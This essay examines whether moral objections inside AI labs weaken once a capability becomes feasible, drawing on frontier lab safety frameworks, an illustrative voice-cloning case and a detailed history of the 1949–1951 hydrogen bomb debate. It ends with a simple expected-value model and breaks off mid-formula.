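# Do Ethical Objections Inside AI Labs Survive Once a Capability Becomes Feasible?

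## What it would mean for an objection to erode

In 1954 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a government security hearing that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase the line when people asked how he could work on a technology that might be dangerous. If Oppenheimer was right, people hold a moral objection to a new capability most firmly while nobody can build it, and drop the objection at about the time it could affect what gets built.

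Whether he was right matters for AI companies because they have made many public promises about what they will not do. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their usage rules list what customers may not do with those models. Their principles, which are usually shorter and vaguer, may name purposes for which they will not build AI at all. Since September 2023, labs have also published safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities they will test for (the standard example is help with making biological weapons) and the protections they will put in place if a model turns out to have them. Twelve companies had such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research group that first proposed the idea.

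These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law now requires some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. Once the law requires what a lab had promised, the lab's compliance is weaker evidence of how strongly people there believe in the promise.

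Many of these promises contain a commitment to forgo, meaning a stated decision not to build, release or permit some use of a capability that one could pursue. A promise not to do something impossible doesn't qualify, because the company gives nothing up by making it.

### The claim in four premises

Oppenheimer's remark runs several things together. The claim that objections erode needs four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

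1. People sincerely objected to a capability.
2. The capability later became feasible.
3. The objection then weakened.
4. It weakened because the capability had become feasible, and not because anyone had answered the reasons for it.

It is hard to tell whether an objection is sincere when nobody can yet build the thing in question, because objecting requires no sacrifice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement is good evidence that the worry is common inside the labs, but much weaker evidence of what the signatories would give up. They asked the US government to support tools for slowing down and did not commit to slowing down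 themselves. A contract that a company turned down, or a job that somebody left, would be stronger evidence.

Feasibility means how likely an effort is to succeed at acceptable cost, in the judgment of the people deciding at the time. People often object to a project partly because they think it will not work. Someone might call a project both wrong and a waste of the best engineers. If a design then works, they can reasonably drop the complaint about waste. The erosion claim is about whether their moral objection survives without the practical one.

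An objection can erode openly, as when a company deletes a line from its principles. It can also erode when people stop voicing it. Their silence is difficult to interpret because they may have changed their minds, lost the argument, or signed a confidentiality agreement.

Oppenheimer's claim depends mostly on its causal premise, that the objection would have stood if the capability had stayed out of reach and everything else had gone as it did. Nobody can rerun events to check this. The effect of feasibility is also hard to separate from that of competition. When one lab can do something, its rivals are usually close behind, so "we can do this now" and "they will do it if we don't" tend to come up within the same few months. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. A lab that gives in to that pressure may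 be acting badly, but its case is weak evidence for Oppenheimer's claim, because the same lab might have held out if it had no rivals.

### Erosion and its look-alikes

Several quite different events look the same from outside, because in each one a company refused to do something and later agreed to it. The table lists these events and the kind of evidence that would point to each.

| Term | What happens | What would point to it |
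|---|---|---|
| Erosion | An objection weakens because the capability became feasible, though the reasons given for the objection still apply | The old reasons stand unanswered, and little has changed except that the thing now works |
| Revision | The objectors withdraw because new evidence or argument answered their reasons | A finding that bears on the original reason and came before the change of position |
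| Lapse | An objection that was conditional from the start ends because events have met its stated condition | The condition appears in writing from before the capability arrived |
| Overruling | Someone with authority orders the capability to go ahead while the objectors still object | Dissent that continues after the order |
| Replacement | The organisation's position changes because objectors left and others took their place | The people who left still hold their old view |

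A company can go from refusal to enthusiasm because objectors were overruled or replaced, without anyone in it changing their mind. Someone who had read only the company's published rules could not tell whether this had happened. Oppenheimer was talking about how individuals think, so a reversal of this kind does not support his claim, though it may discourage anyone who relied on the refusal.

Most disputes will fall between revision and erosion. Hardly anyone drops a principle without offering a reason that sounds like an answer, so one has to check whether it addresses the original objection. Suppose a lab objected to a tool because criminals would use it for fraud. A careful study finding that fraud did not follow would answer that objection, but the observation that customers love the tool would not, even though it may be true and may have decided the matter.

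The categories can also overlap. If managers persuade half of a reluctant team and overrule the rest, the reversal is part revision and part overruling, and there is little point in assigning it to only one category.

### Making, releasing and using

People can object to making a thing at all, to releasing it outside the company, or to some particular use of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate among lab staff in late 2026 over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Some insiders went further and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which explains why an objection to releasing a model cannot replace an objection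 to making it.

The safety frameworks also treat deployment and development separately. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development, but only six set both. Under OpenAI's framework, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the level it calls "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model under development reaches "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

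A lab that only ever objected to release has therefore broken no promise by building. But a lab that once objected to building, and now objects only to careless release, has given up a good deal, even if the new rule is worded as strictly as the old one. Oppenheimer described this kind of shift, in which people keep arguing, but about what to do with a thing that already exists.

An objection can also be absolute, meaning the company will not build the capability at all, or conditional, meaning the objection holds only until some condition is met. Most of what the labs have promised in their safety frameworks is conditional. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it described the principle behind the original version as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company was to introduce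 stricter safeguards.

Some conditional objections sound absolute. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrendered human control. They ruled out only that way of building it. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives one belief, that people should stay in control, as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would follow if one did not. Because the terms are so loose, almost any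 later decision to go ahead could look as if they had abandoned their objection.

Even a carefully written condition may be hard to apply. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It then found the defined thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. If Anthropic cannot tell whether its own model has met a condition it wrote, outsiders probably cannot either.

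All twelve frameworks also provide for their own amendment, and companies do amend them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after the company announced version 3.0. A changed text therefore does not prove erosion by itself, but it is a reason to find out which promise changed and how the company justified the change.

### A test of stated reasons

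The test for erosion is to list the reasons the objectors stated at the time, determine which of them still held when the position changed, and identify what else had changed by then, such as a war, a rival, funding, or the people involved.

The definition includes "at the time" because people remember their own reversals favorably. A memo or policy text from the period is better evidence than an interview ten years later. But these records don't show unstated reasons, and a company may have cited ethics when its real concern was cost.

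Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed about 160 academic and other sources on why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, development difficulties, the organisation's internal dynamics, lack of resources, and legal concerns. In real cases from an AI incident database and a practitioner survey, they found varied motives that often had nothing to do with ethics. The work covers AI projects in many fields, not frontier labs in particular, so it doesn't establish how often ethics is the reason at those labs. When a lab reverses a decision to hold back, the six groups can serve as a checklist of what else may have changed. If a lab held back because its data were poor or computing was expensive, it will go ahead when those problems ease,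 and no ethical objection will have eroded because none was holding it back.

Imagine a lab that refuses to offer voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice from a recording. It says publicly that criminals could use it to impersonate people without their consent, and that it will keep refusing until it can check that the speaker has consented. Two years later it builds such a check, tests it thoroughly and launches the product. The objection has lapsed rather than eroded, because the check deals with the stated reason for refusing. This is true even if a competitor launched something similar the same spring. But it depends on how the check works. If the customer only has to tick a box, a fraudster can tick it too, and the reason for refusing still applies.

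Suppose another lab has the same refusal on the same grounds, but its early models produce flat, robotic imitations. In March it finishes a model that does the job well. Before the end of the month it drops the refusal from its usage rules, although it has no consent check. The stated reason for refusing still holds and is, if anything, stronger, because a convincing imitation is more useful to a fraudster than a bad one. The timing suggests that the lab dropped the refusal because the capability had become feasible, which is what erosion would look like.

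The launch may have an explanation other than erosion. If the chief executive ordered it over the protests of the safety team, the objection was overruled. If the safety team had resigned in January, it is more likely that the objectors were replaced than that they changed their minds. If a competitor had been selling good voice cloning since the previous autumn, the lab may argue that its refusal no longer protects anyone. That argument answers someone who had said "our refusal keeps this out of criminals' hands", but not someone who had said "we should not be the ones to supply it". Whether it meets the lab's original objection therefore depends largely on which of these the lab had stated, and it may well have stated neither clearly.

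A less flattering possibility is that the second lab never objected. Refusing to sell a product that did not work cost it nothing, and it may have written the rule for appearances, in which case there was no objection to erode. Ruling this out would require evidence that the refusal had once cost the lab money, for instance that a large customer asked for voice cloning and went elsewhere.

Real cases will be messier than either of these. If rivals, money and staff all changed in the same year as the technology, the test may be inconclusive, and it is better to leave such a case open than to count it for either side.

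### The selection problem

A company that drops a public promise will probably make the news, but one that considers a capability and decides against it leaves little evidence. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often technological restraint happens because they remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control, while proposed technologies that nobody built become "obscure footnotes". His list of abandoned projects includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, and he thinks the list is probably an undercount.

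Maas also wrote that when a state gives up a promising technology out of moral concern or fear of the risks, later observers tend to assume, mistakenly, that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Someone who reasons this way can never find a counterexample to Oppenheimer's claim, because they treat every case of restraint as a case of infeasibility. It would also be a mistake to count every abandoned project as evidence that moral objections hold, since many on the list, as Maas acknowledged, ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting.

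AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has tried to collect the missing cases. It looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This definition rightly excludes plain self-interest, but it is hard to show that anyone was tempted. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, covering geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. The value at stake was hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but much of it would have gone to the public. Earlier covid vaccines, for example, would have saved many lives, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. AI Impacts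 calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The project also finds its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work, which favours cases that somebody already remembers.

With AI companies, the bias runs in both directions. Labs work in secret, so quiet restraint goes unrecorded, but so does the quiet reversal of an objection that staff raised only in private. Companies also have good reason to publicise restraint that reflects well on them. To show that Anthropic was willing to hold back, its spokesperson cited the company's decision to delay training a recent model so that it could improve security. OpenAI has likewise publicised a pause in training its most capable models in September 2026, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. Both may be good examples, but they are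 the ones the companies chose to publicise.

Selective reporting can make erosion look much more common than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs hold 100 objections, of which 10 give way and 90 hold, and that the press reports every reversal but only one in ten of the objections that hold. A reader will then know of 10 reversals and 9 cases of restraint, and will conclude that objections fail more often than not, when the true rate is one in ten. Nobody knows the real reporting rates for AI companies, so a tally of known reversals can show that erosion happens, if some of the cases pass the test, but not how often.

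## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1942 to 1954

Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" while explaining his part in the hydrogen bomb, so his claim should fit this case best. The case is also unusually well documented, because the scientists who argued over the bomb left letters, diaries and committee minutes from the time. A hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen. Its power has no built-in upper limit, and in 1949 the government's advisers expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs.

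*In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), divides the story into five stages. The physicist Edward Teller supported the bomb throughout, but most of the other leading figures changed position, several of them more than once. The paper argues against the usual picture of two fixed camps, with Teller leading the supporters, and Oppenheimer and James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, leading the opponents.

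| | 1942 to August 1945 | August 1945 to early 1947 | Early 1947 to August 1949 | September 1949 to mid-1950 | From mid-1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted it in 1951, tried to stop the first test in 1952 |
| Enrico Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviets built one | Worked on it |
| Hans Bethe | For | No objection | No objection | Against | Worked on it |
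| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | For, but asked for a halt to testing in 1954 |
| Ernest Lawrence | For | Against | Little involved | For | For |

All five were physicists who had held senior posts in the wartime atomic bomb project.

### Support, opposition and support again

In 1942 the physicists thought the atomic bomb would be so simple to assemble that they could put their main effort into the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The atomic bomb proved harder than they expected, and by early 1944 their calculations had revealed serious obstacles to the Super as well. For both reasons, Los Alamos, the laboratory that Oppenheimer directed, gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war. Galison and Bernstein found that none of the Los Alamos scientists objected to investigating it on moral, scientific or strategic grounds. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran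 American wartime research, worried about a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union but hid their worries from the scientists. In June 1945 a government advisory panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton put the Super first on its list of recommended nuclear work.

The same four men reversed themselves within about three months, during which the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 17 August they told the Secretary of War that the Super had "quite favorable technical prospects", but warned that better weapons could not by themselves keep the country safe. By late September they opposed building it. Compton wrote in a letter summarising their view that "we should prefer defeat in war" to a victory that depended on the human disaster the bomb would cause. He suggested reconsidering the question in ten years, when an international government might exist to supervise the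 work.

This fits poorly with Oppenheimer's claim. The panel did not object when the Super was a new idea, but later objected even while telling the government that the weapon would probably work. The difference was that its members now knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. However, Oppenheimer had estimated that the Super would take at least three years, so nobody in 1945 had to maintain the objection when a finished design was available.

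Teller disagreed at once. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". This was one of several arguments at the time that the bomb had to be built because somebody could build it. A conference at Los Alamos the following April concluded that a Super would probably work. Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi stayed away from the conference, and Teller helped write its report.

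The objectors changed their minds more because of diplomacy than because of physics. At the end of 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. By February 1947 Fermi was urging the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, to pursue the Super. Oppenheimer resisted weakly, arguing that many of their colleagues were prejudiced against weapons work, and then went along. Compton came to support the Super in 1947 or 1948, because he had grown more afraid of the Soviets and wanted the United States to have the weapon first.

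They could easily give this support because the project hardly existed, just as people can easily object to a weapon that nobody can build. Teller later estimated that three senior physicists put a total of eleven months into the Super between 1947 and 1949, with two or three helpers doing calculations. Conant did tell his fellow advisers in June 1948 that even work on an intermediate weapon disturbed him. But the advisers did not have to decide how much they minded until someone proposed to spend a lot of money.

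### The October 1949 report

That happened after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Los Alamos had assumed the Soviets would need until 1952. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project, and Lawrence went to Washington with his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez to lobby for the same. The Commission asked its nine-member scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. Eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October.

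The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but no member would endorse making it a high priority. They said their reasons came "in large part" from the technical nature of the project. Only a full test would show whether a design worked, they might need many tests, and they could not say whether the bomb would be cheaper than atomic bombs for the same damage. They also objected on moral grounds that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so its use would go much further than the atomic bomb in "exterminating civilian populations".

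The members then split over what the country should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think an American super bomb would deter the Soviets from building their own. They wrote that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. They saw forgoing the weapon as a chance to set an example and place some limit on the totality of war.

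Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted President Truman to say that starting a programme to develop it was wrong on ethical principle, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a major test by another country even without inspectors. Despite their absolute condemnation of the bomb, their proposal was conditional. Galison and Bernstein take it to imply that America would need the bomb if the Soviets built one, and complain that neither man explained why, even though both thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

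Several of these positions were only days old. On 21 October, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he doubted that "the miserable thing" would work. Nine days later he signed the statement that nobody should ever produce it. He later gave much of the credit to Conant, who had told him early in October that the bomb would be built "over my dead body". David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, noted in his diary on the Saturday of the meeting that Rabi was completely on the other side from Conant and that Fermi thought the country had to explore and make the bomb. The next day both men signed a statement against it. The objection may have been sincere, but the group had not yet had to defend it for long.

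When the committee met again in December, it repeated its advice and defended it. Lee DuBridge, a physicist who was president of Caltech, set out the practical case against the Super in a letter to Lilienthal. Thirty atomic bombs could probably replace one Super against any realistic target, and each Super would use material that could make eight atomic bombs. Even so, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be two or three times cheaper for the area it destroyed. In the end he relied on the moral argument that the Super was useful only for annihilating large cities.

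Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought this distinction made no sense. He asked Truman what the moral difference was between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. DuBridge answered that if America's moral position was already bad, the country should "make it better rather than worse".

The committee combined moral reasons with doubts about cost and reliability, so its members did not have to say whether they would oppose a cheap hydrogen bomb that worked. The majority's use of the word "never" suggests that they would have, but their report is uncertain evidence of how strong the moral objection was by itself.

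### Truman decides first

The atomic energy commissioners voted three to two against the hydrogen bomb in November 1949. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Defense Department and most of McMahon's committee wanted it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose opinion Truman trusted, could not see how setting an example would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, Truman ordered the Commission to continue work on the bomb and to release no further official information about the project without his approval.

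The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, had been a Soviet spy. Partly because of this, he signed a secret order on 10 March to prepare for production, although no one yet knew whether the bomb would work.

Truman gave both orders about a year before the idea that made the design elegant. The design at the time was clumsy, expensive and possibly unworkable, so elegance cannot have persuaded him, and in the terms set out earlier, he overruled the objectors.

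Some objectors did begin to argue about use instead of manufacture, as Oppenheimer later described, but they were reacting to Truman's order, since there had not yet been a technical success. Within days of the order, twelve physicists, including Bethe, asked the United States to pledge not to be the first to use a hydrogen bomb, though they still deplored the project.

The project's prospects then got worse. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in the existing design would die out. The estimated resources needed also rose, and the Commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, warned Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more atomic bombs.

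Yet former opponents started to help in this period. Fermi had already gone to Los Alamos to work with Ulam on the calculations. Bethe had told the laboratory in February 1950 that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but that he might reconsider if war broke out. The Korean War began that June, and China entered it five months later.

Galison and Bernstein write in their narrative that Bethe and other holdouts then reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, and that Bethe still hoped it would prove impossible. In their conclusion, they date the start of his consulting somewhat later, to about the time the new design became known. Both dates fall after the Korean War had broken out, but it is less certain whether he began before the breakthrough.

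### The new design and the last attempt to stop it

Early in 1951 Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with work of his own, and on 9 March they issued a joint secret report. The Teller-Ulam idea removed the main obstacles and made the weapon practical and comparatively cheap, at least on paper, when it had previously looked unwieldy and perhaps unworkable.

Oppenheimer hosted a meeting in Princeton from 16 to 18 June to assess the programme. All five commissioners attended, along with five members of the advisory committee and physicists including Bethe and Fermi. Teller was not on the list of speakers but insisted on presenting the new design. He later reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" it, and he had no reason to exaggerate this, since he went on to testify against Oppenheimer. The committee's formal verdict that October was less enthusiastic, calling the approach "certainly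 interesting, possibly encouraging".

Bethe now joined the effort in earnest, as did Rabi, who consulted for a hydrogen bomb project that the physicist John Wheeler had set up at Princeton. Galison and Bernstein call the new design the real turning point for most of the scientists. Their judgment deserves weight because they also document all the earlier reversals. They also cite other reasons for the change, including the war and a growing sense that open opposition was futile.

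Richard Feynman, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, did not join the hydrogen bomb project. In March 1950 Los Alamos listed him as "pretty definitely 'no'". Wheeler, his former teacher, tried again on 29 March 1951, less than three weeks after the Teller-Ulam report. He put the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more and told Feynman he could make a bigger difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman declined. Galison and Bernstein give no reason for his refusal, and he already had plans to spend the following year in Brazil. Wheeler's appeal was also mostly about the danger of war and the shortage of good theorists, so Feynman may not have known how elegant the new design was. His refusal shows that a physicist could decline in 1951, but it is weak evidence that a moral objection survived the breakthrough.

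Oppenheimer's conduct in 1952 is better evidence. That spring Acheson set up a panel on arms control whose members included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. To Acheson's surprise, the panel tried to stop the first full hydrogen bomb test, due that autumn, and to bar such tests altogether. Its members argued that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and that the United States might still be able to agree a ban with the Soviets before the first test. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar in 1949. The panel found no support in Washington, and the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on 1 November.

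Oppenheimer was already arguing about the device before it exploded, when it was a very good design but not yet a technical success. This doesn't fit the account he gave two years later, that people go ahead first and argue only after their technical success.

### What Oppenheimer told the hearing

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953 and held a closed hearing in April and May 1954, in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was a central issue. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* contain the full text, including passages the government cut from the version it published in 1954. Polenberg's abridged edition, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), places the "technically sweet" remark on 13 April, the second day of the hearing.

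Oppenheimer's example of the rule was the atomic bomb. He thought nobody had opposed making it and that the debates had been about what to do with it afterwards. He was roughly right, since Galison and Bernstein found that almost no scientist challenged the project before Germany's defeat. But the atomic bomb is a poor example of erosion, because there was hardly any objection to erode. He then said of the hydrogen bomb that he could not very well imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if he and his colleagues had known what they knew by early 1951. He did not say that they would have made the opposite recommendation.

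On 16 April he compared the two programmes. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, so it had also been possible to argue that one would not want the bomb even if one could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The remaining problem was the military, political and humane one of what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

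This account is more specific than the famous remark. The weakness of the 1949 design made it easier to object on moral grounds, because people did not have to weigh the objection against a weapon that would work. When the design improved, the moral question shifted from whether to make the bomb to what to do with it. Oppenheimer did not suggest that anyone had answered the charge of genocide. If his account is true, the objection to making the bomb eroded in the sense defined earlier.

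Oppenheimer may have believed his account, but he also had strong reasons to tell the story this way. His critics said that he had opposed the bomb and then obstructed it after the president's decision. The chemist Kenneth Pitzer, a former research director at the Commission, told the FBI in 1952 that Oppenheimer was still impeding the work and had persuaded other scientists to stay away. Dropping a technical objection when the technical facts changed would look like the normal work of a government adviser, while still holding a moral objection in 1952 would have looked much more like the obstruction his critics alleged.

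Oppenheimer's memory was not fully reliable either. In an exchange reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he testified that there had been no communication with Glenn Seaborg, the committee member who missed the October 1949 meeting. The board's counsel, Roger Robb, then produced a letter that Seaborg had sent him two weeks before the meeting. Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should not make one. Oppenheimer may have forgotten the letter. The transcript also contains errors. In one example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, he appears to say that you can't make "an anomalous rise twice", when he was talking about an omelet. A single word in the transcript, such as "tone", is therefore weak evidence.

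Oppenheimer's letter to Conant of 21 October 1949 is a better guide to what he thought before the 1951 breakthrough, and it supports part of his testimony. He complained that the bomb might not work, that it might be too cumbersome to deliver except by ox cart, and that it would make war plans even more lopsided, but he did not mention genocide. He also wrote that exploring the weapon "does have to be done", so the elegance of the 1951 design cannot have been what first persuaded him that the work was necessary.

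The Secretary of Energy vacated the decision against Oppenheimer in December 2022. The order concerns how the government treated him and does not affect whether his account of 1949 is accurate.

### The stated reasons, person by person

Compton's reversal is the most striking because nothing that happened later answered his original objection. In 1945 he had written that the panel would rather lose a war than win one with this bomb. A more hostile Soviet Union made war more likely, but that should not have made someone who really preferred defeat want the bomb more. As in erosion, he gave up his objection while the reason for it still held, but he did so out of fear of a rival and not because of a better design, so none of the five terms quite fits. Lawrence's case looks similar, except that it is unclear how much of his objection was left by 1949, when he began campaigning for the Super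 in response to the Soviet atomic bomb.

Bethe's change was mostly a lapse. He had said before the breakthrough that war might change his mind and, as Galison and Bernstein note, he had never ruled out helping if a Soviet bomb looked likely to come first. The Korean War arguably met the first condition, although it was probably a smaller war than he had in mind. The new design affected the second, because if Americans could build the bomb, Soviet physicists could too. Feasibility therefore mattered to Bethe chiefly because it affected what he expected a rival to do. His deeper objection, that a country which obliterated Russian cities would lose the values it was defending, was still unanswered when he went to work on the bomb.

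Fermi does not fit Oppenheimer's pattern. He helped with the bomb in 1950, when his own calculations were making it look impossible. Truman had never offered the Soviets the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so Fermi's condition had not been met. He most likely helped because he accepted being overruled, and he may still have thought the bomb was evil while he worked on it.

Rabi's case is harder to judge. The Princeton project he advised moved into its own quarters in May 1951, after the Teller-Ulam report, so his objection could have weakened once the bomb looked feasible. But he had not been a steady opponent. By Alvarez's later account, Rabi welcomed the Berkeley physicists back to weapons work in October 1949, a few weeks before he signed the statement calling the Super evil. By 1953 he was warning Strauss that the Soviets might be making faster progress than the Americans. The evidence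 does not show which of these moved him in 1951, so his case should stay open.

Oppenheimer is the best candidate for erosion, though even his case is mixed. The Teller-Ulam design resolved his technical and economic objections, so he had good reason to drop those. But it did not address the fear of genocide, and it made a weapon of genocide more likely to exist, so his warm support at Princeton for the design looks like at least partial erosion. However, he had once objected even while calling the technical prospects favourable, and a year after Princeton he was trying to stop the test. In 1957 he told an interviewer that going along with Conant in 1949 had been a mistake, which suggests that some of the objection had never been fully his own.

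Conant seems to have maintained his objection. When he left the advisory committee in June 1952, he wrote in his diary that he was finished with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad". He was an administrator by then and was not being asked to solve the bomb's equations, so he felt less drawn to the problem than a theorist like Bethe may have. Truman had chosen not to reappoint him, Oppenheimer or DuBridge after a campaign by supporters of the bomb. Three of the original members, including Fermi, had already left in 1950 when their terms expired. Any change in the committee's advice between 1949 and 1952 was therefore partly due to its change in membership.

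### Whether restraint would have been safe

Compton and Bethe were moved by fear that the Soviets would get the bomb first. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have held back, watched for Soviet tests and still had time to respond, with its atomic bombs as protection in the meantime. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry in March 1954, and the Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months later. American atomic bombs were also becoming much more powerful. Two weeks after the first thermonuclear test in 1952, the United States exploded one about forty times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

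The usual reply is that Stalin would not have stopped. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a good answer to the six advisers who hoped to lead by example, but a weaker one to York, because his argument allows for the Soviets going ahead.

A more serious difficulty is that York made his argument knowing the test dates, which Truman did not know when he had to decide. In 1950 the Soviets had just tested an atomic bomb about three years earlier than Los Alamos had estimated. The United States also could not have been sure of catching up quickly if it had waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb test. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the Teller-Ulam idea was a matter of inspiration, and that nobody could have predicted when it would come. After a Soviet test, the United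 States might have needed the same inspiration in a hurry. Teller thought the idea had grown naturally out of earlier work, and if he was right, York's plan would have been safer than Bethe's account suggests.

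## How better odds and rivals change a decision when values do not

People who object to a capability often also weigh what it would be good for, what it would take to build, and whether it would work. If the odds of success improve, they can join a project they once refused to work on, even though their moral objection counts for as much as before.

A small model makes this easier to see. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, B the benefit if it does, M the moral cost if it does, and C the cost of trying, which the builders pay whether or not it works. The project is worth attempting when

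p(B − M) > C

The table uses invented numbers, with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 20. Each entry is p(B − M), so the project goes ahead only where the entry is above 20.

| Moral cost M | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90 |
| 60 | 8 | 36 |
| 120 | −4 | −18 |

Someone who puts the moral cost at 60 refuses until the probability of success, p, passes 0.5, then goes ahead. If they put the cost at 120, they think success would do more harm than good, so better odds make the project look worse. If they still decide to go ahead, something other than the odds must explain the change.

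The objection is as strong after the reversal at M = 60 as it was before. It still subtracts 60, but that was never enough to stop a project that would probably work. An outside observer could mistake the reversal for erosion, because the project became feasible and nobody answered the objection. Someone who reverses for this reason should go on acting as if the objection mattered, perhaps by paying for safeguards or by leaving if the odds fell again. Bethe behaved somewhat like this when he agreed to consult on the hydrogen bomb but still hoped it would prove impossible.

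A breakthrough usually changes more than p. The Teller-Ulam design raised p by making the hydrogen bomb more likely to work, and it lowered C by making the bomb cheaper. Supporters also treat good technical news as a reason to reconsider the decision. Acting Secretary of Defense Foster wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that recent developments were "so significant" that a National Security Council committee should re-evaluate the effort.

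### Adding a rival

Governments rarely defend a weapon by its benefits alone. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) justified continuing work on the bomb as defence against "any possible aggressor" and said the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

To include this in the model, suppose a rival will succeed with probability q, and that the rival's success would cause a loss L which one's own success would prevent. Anyone who holds back faces an expected loss of qL. Anyone who tries still faces it, but only if their own attempt fails. The project is now worth attempting when

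p(B − M + qL) > C

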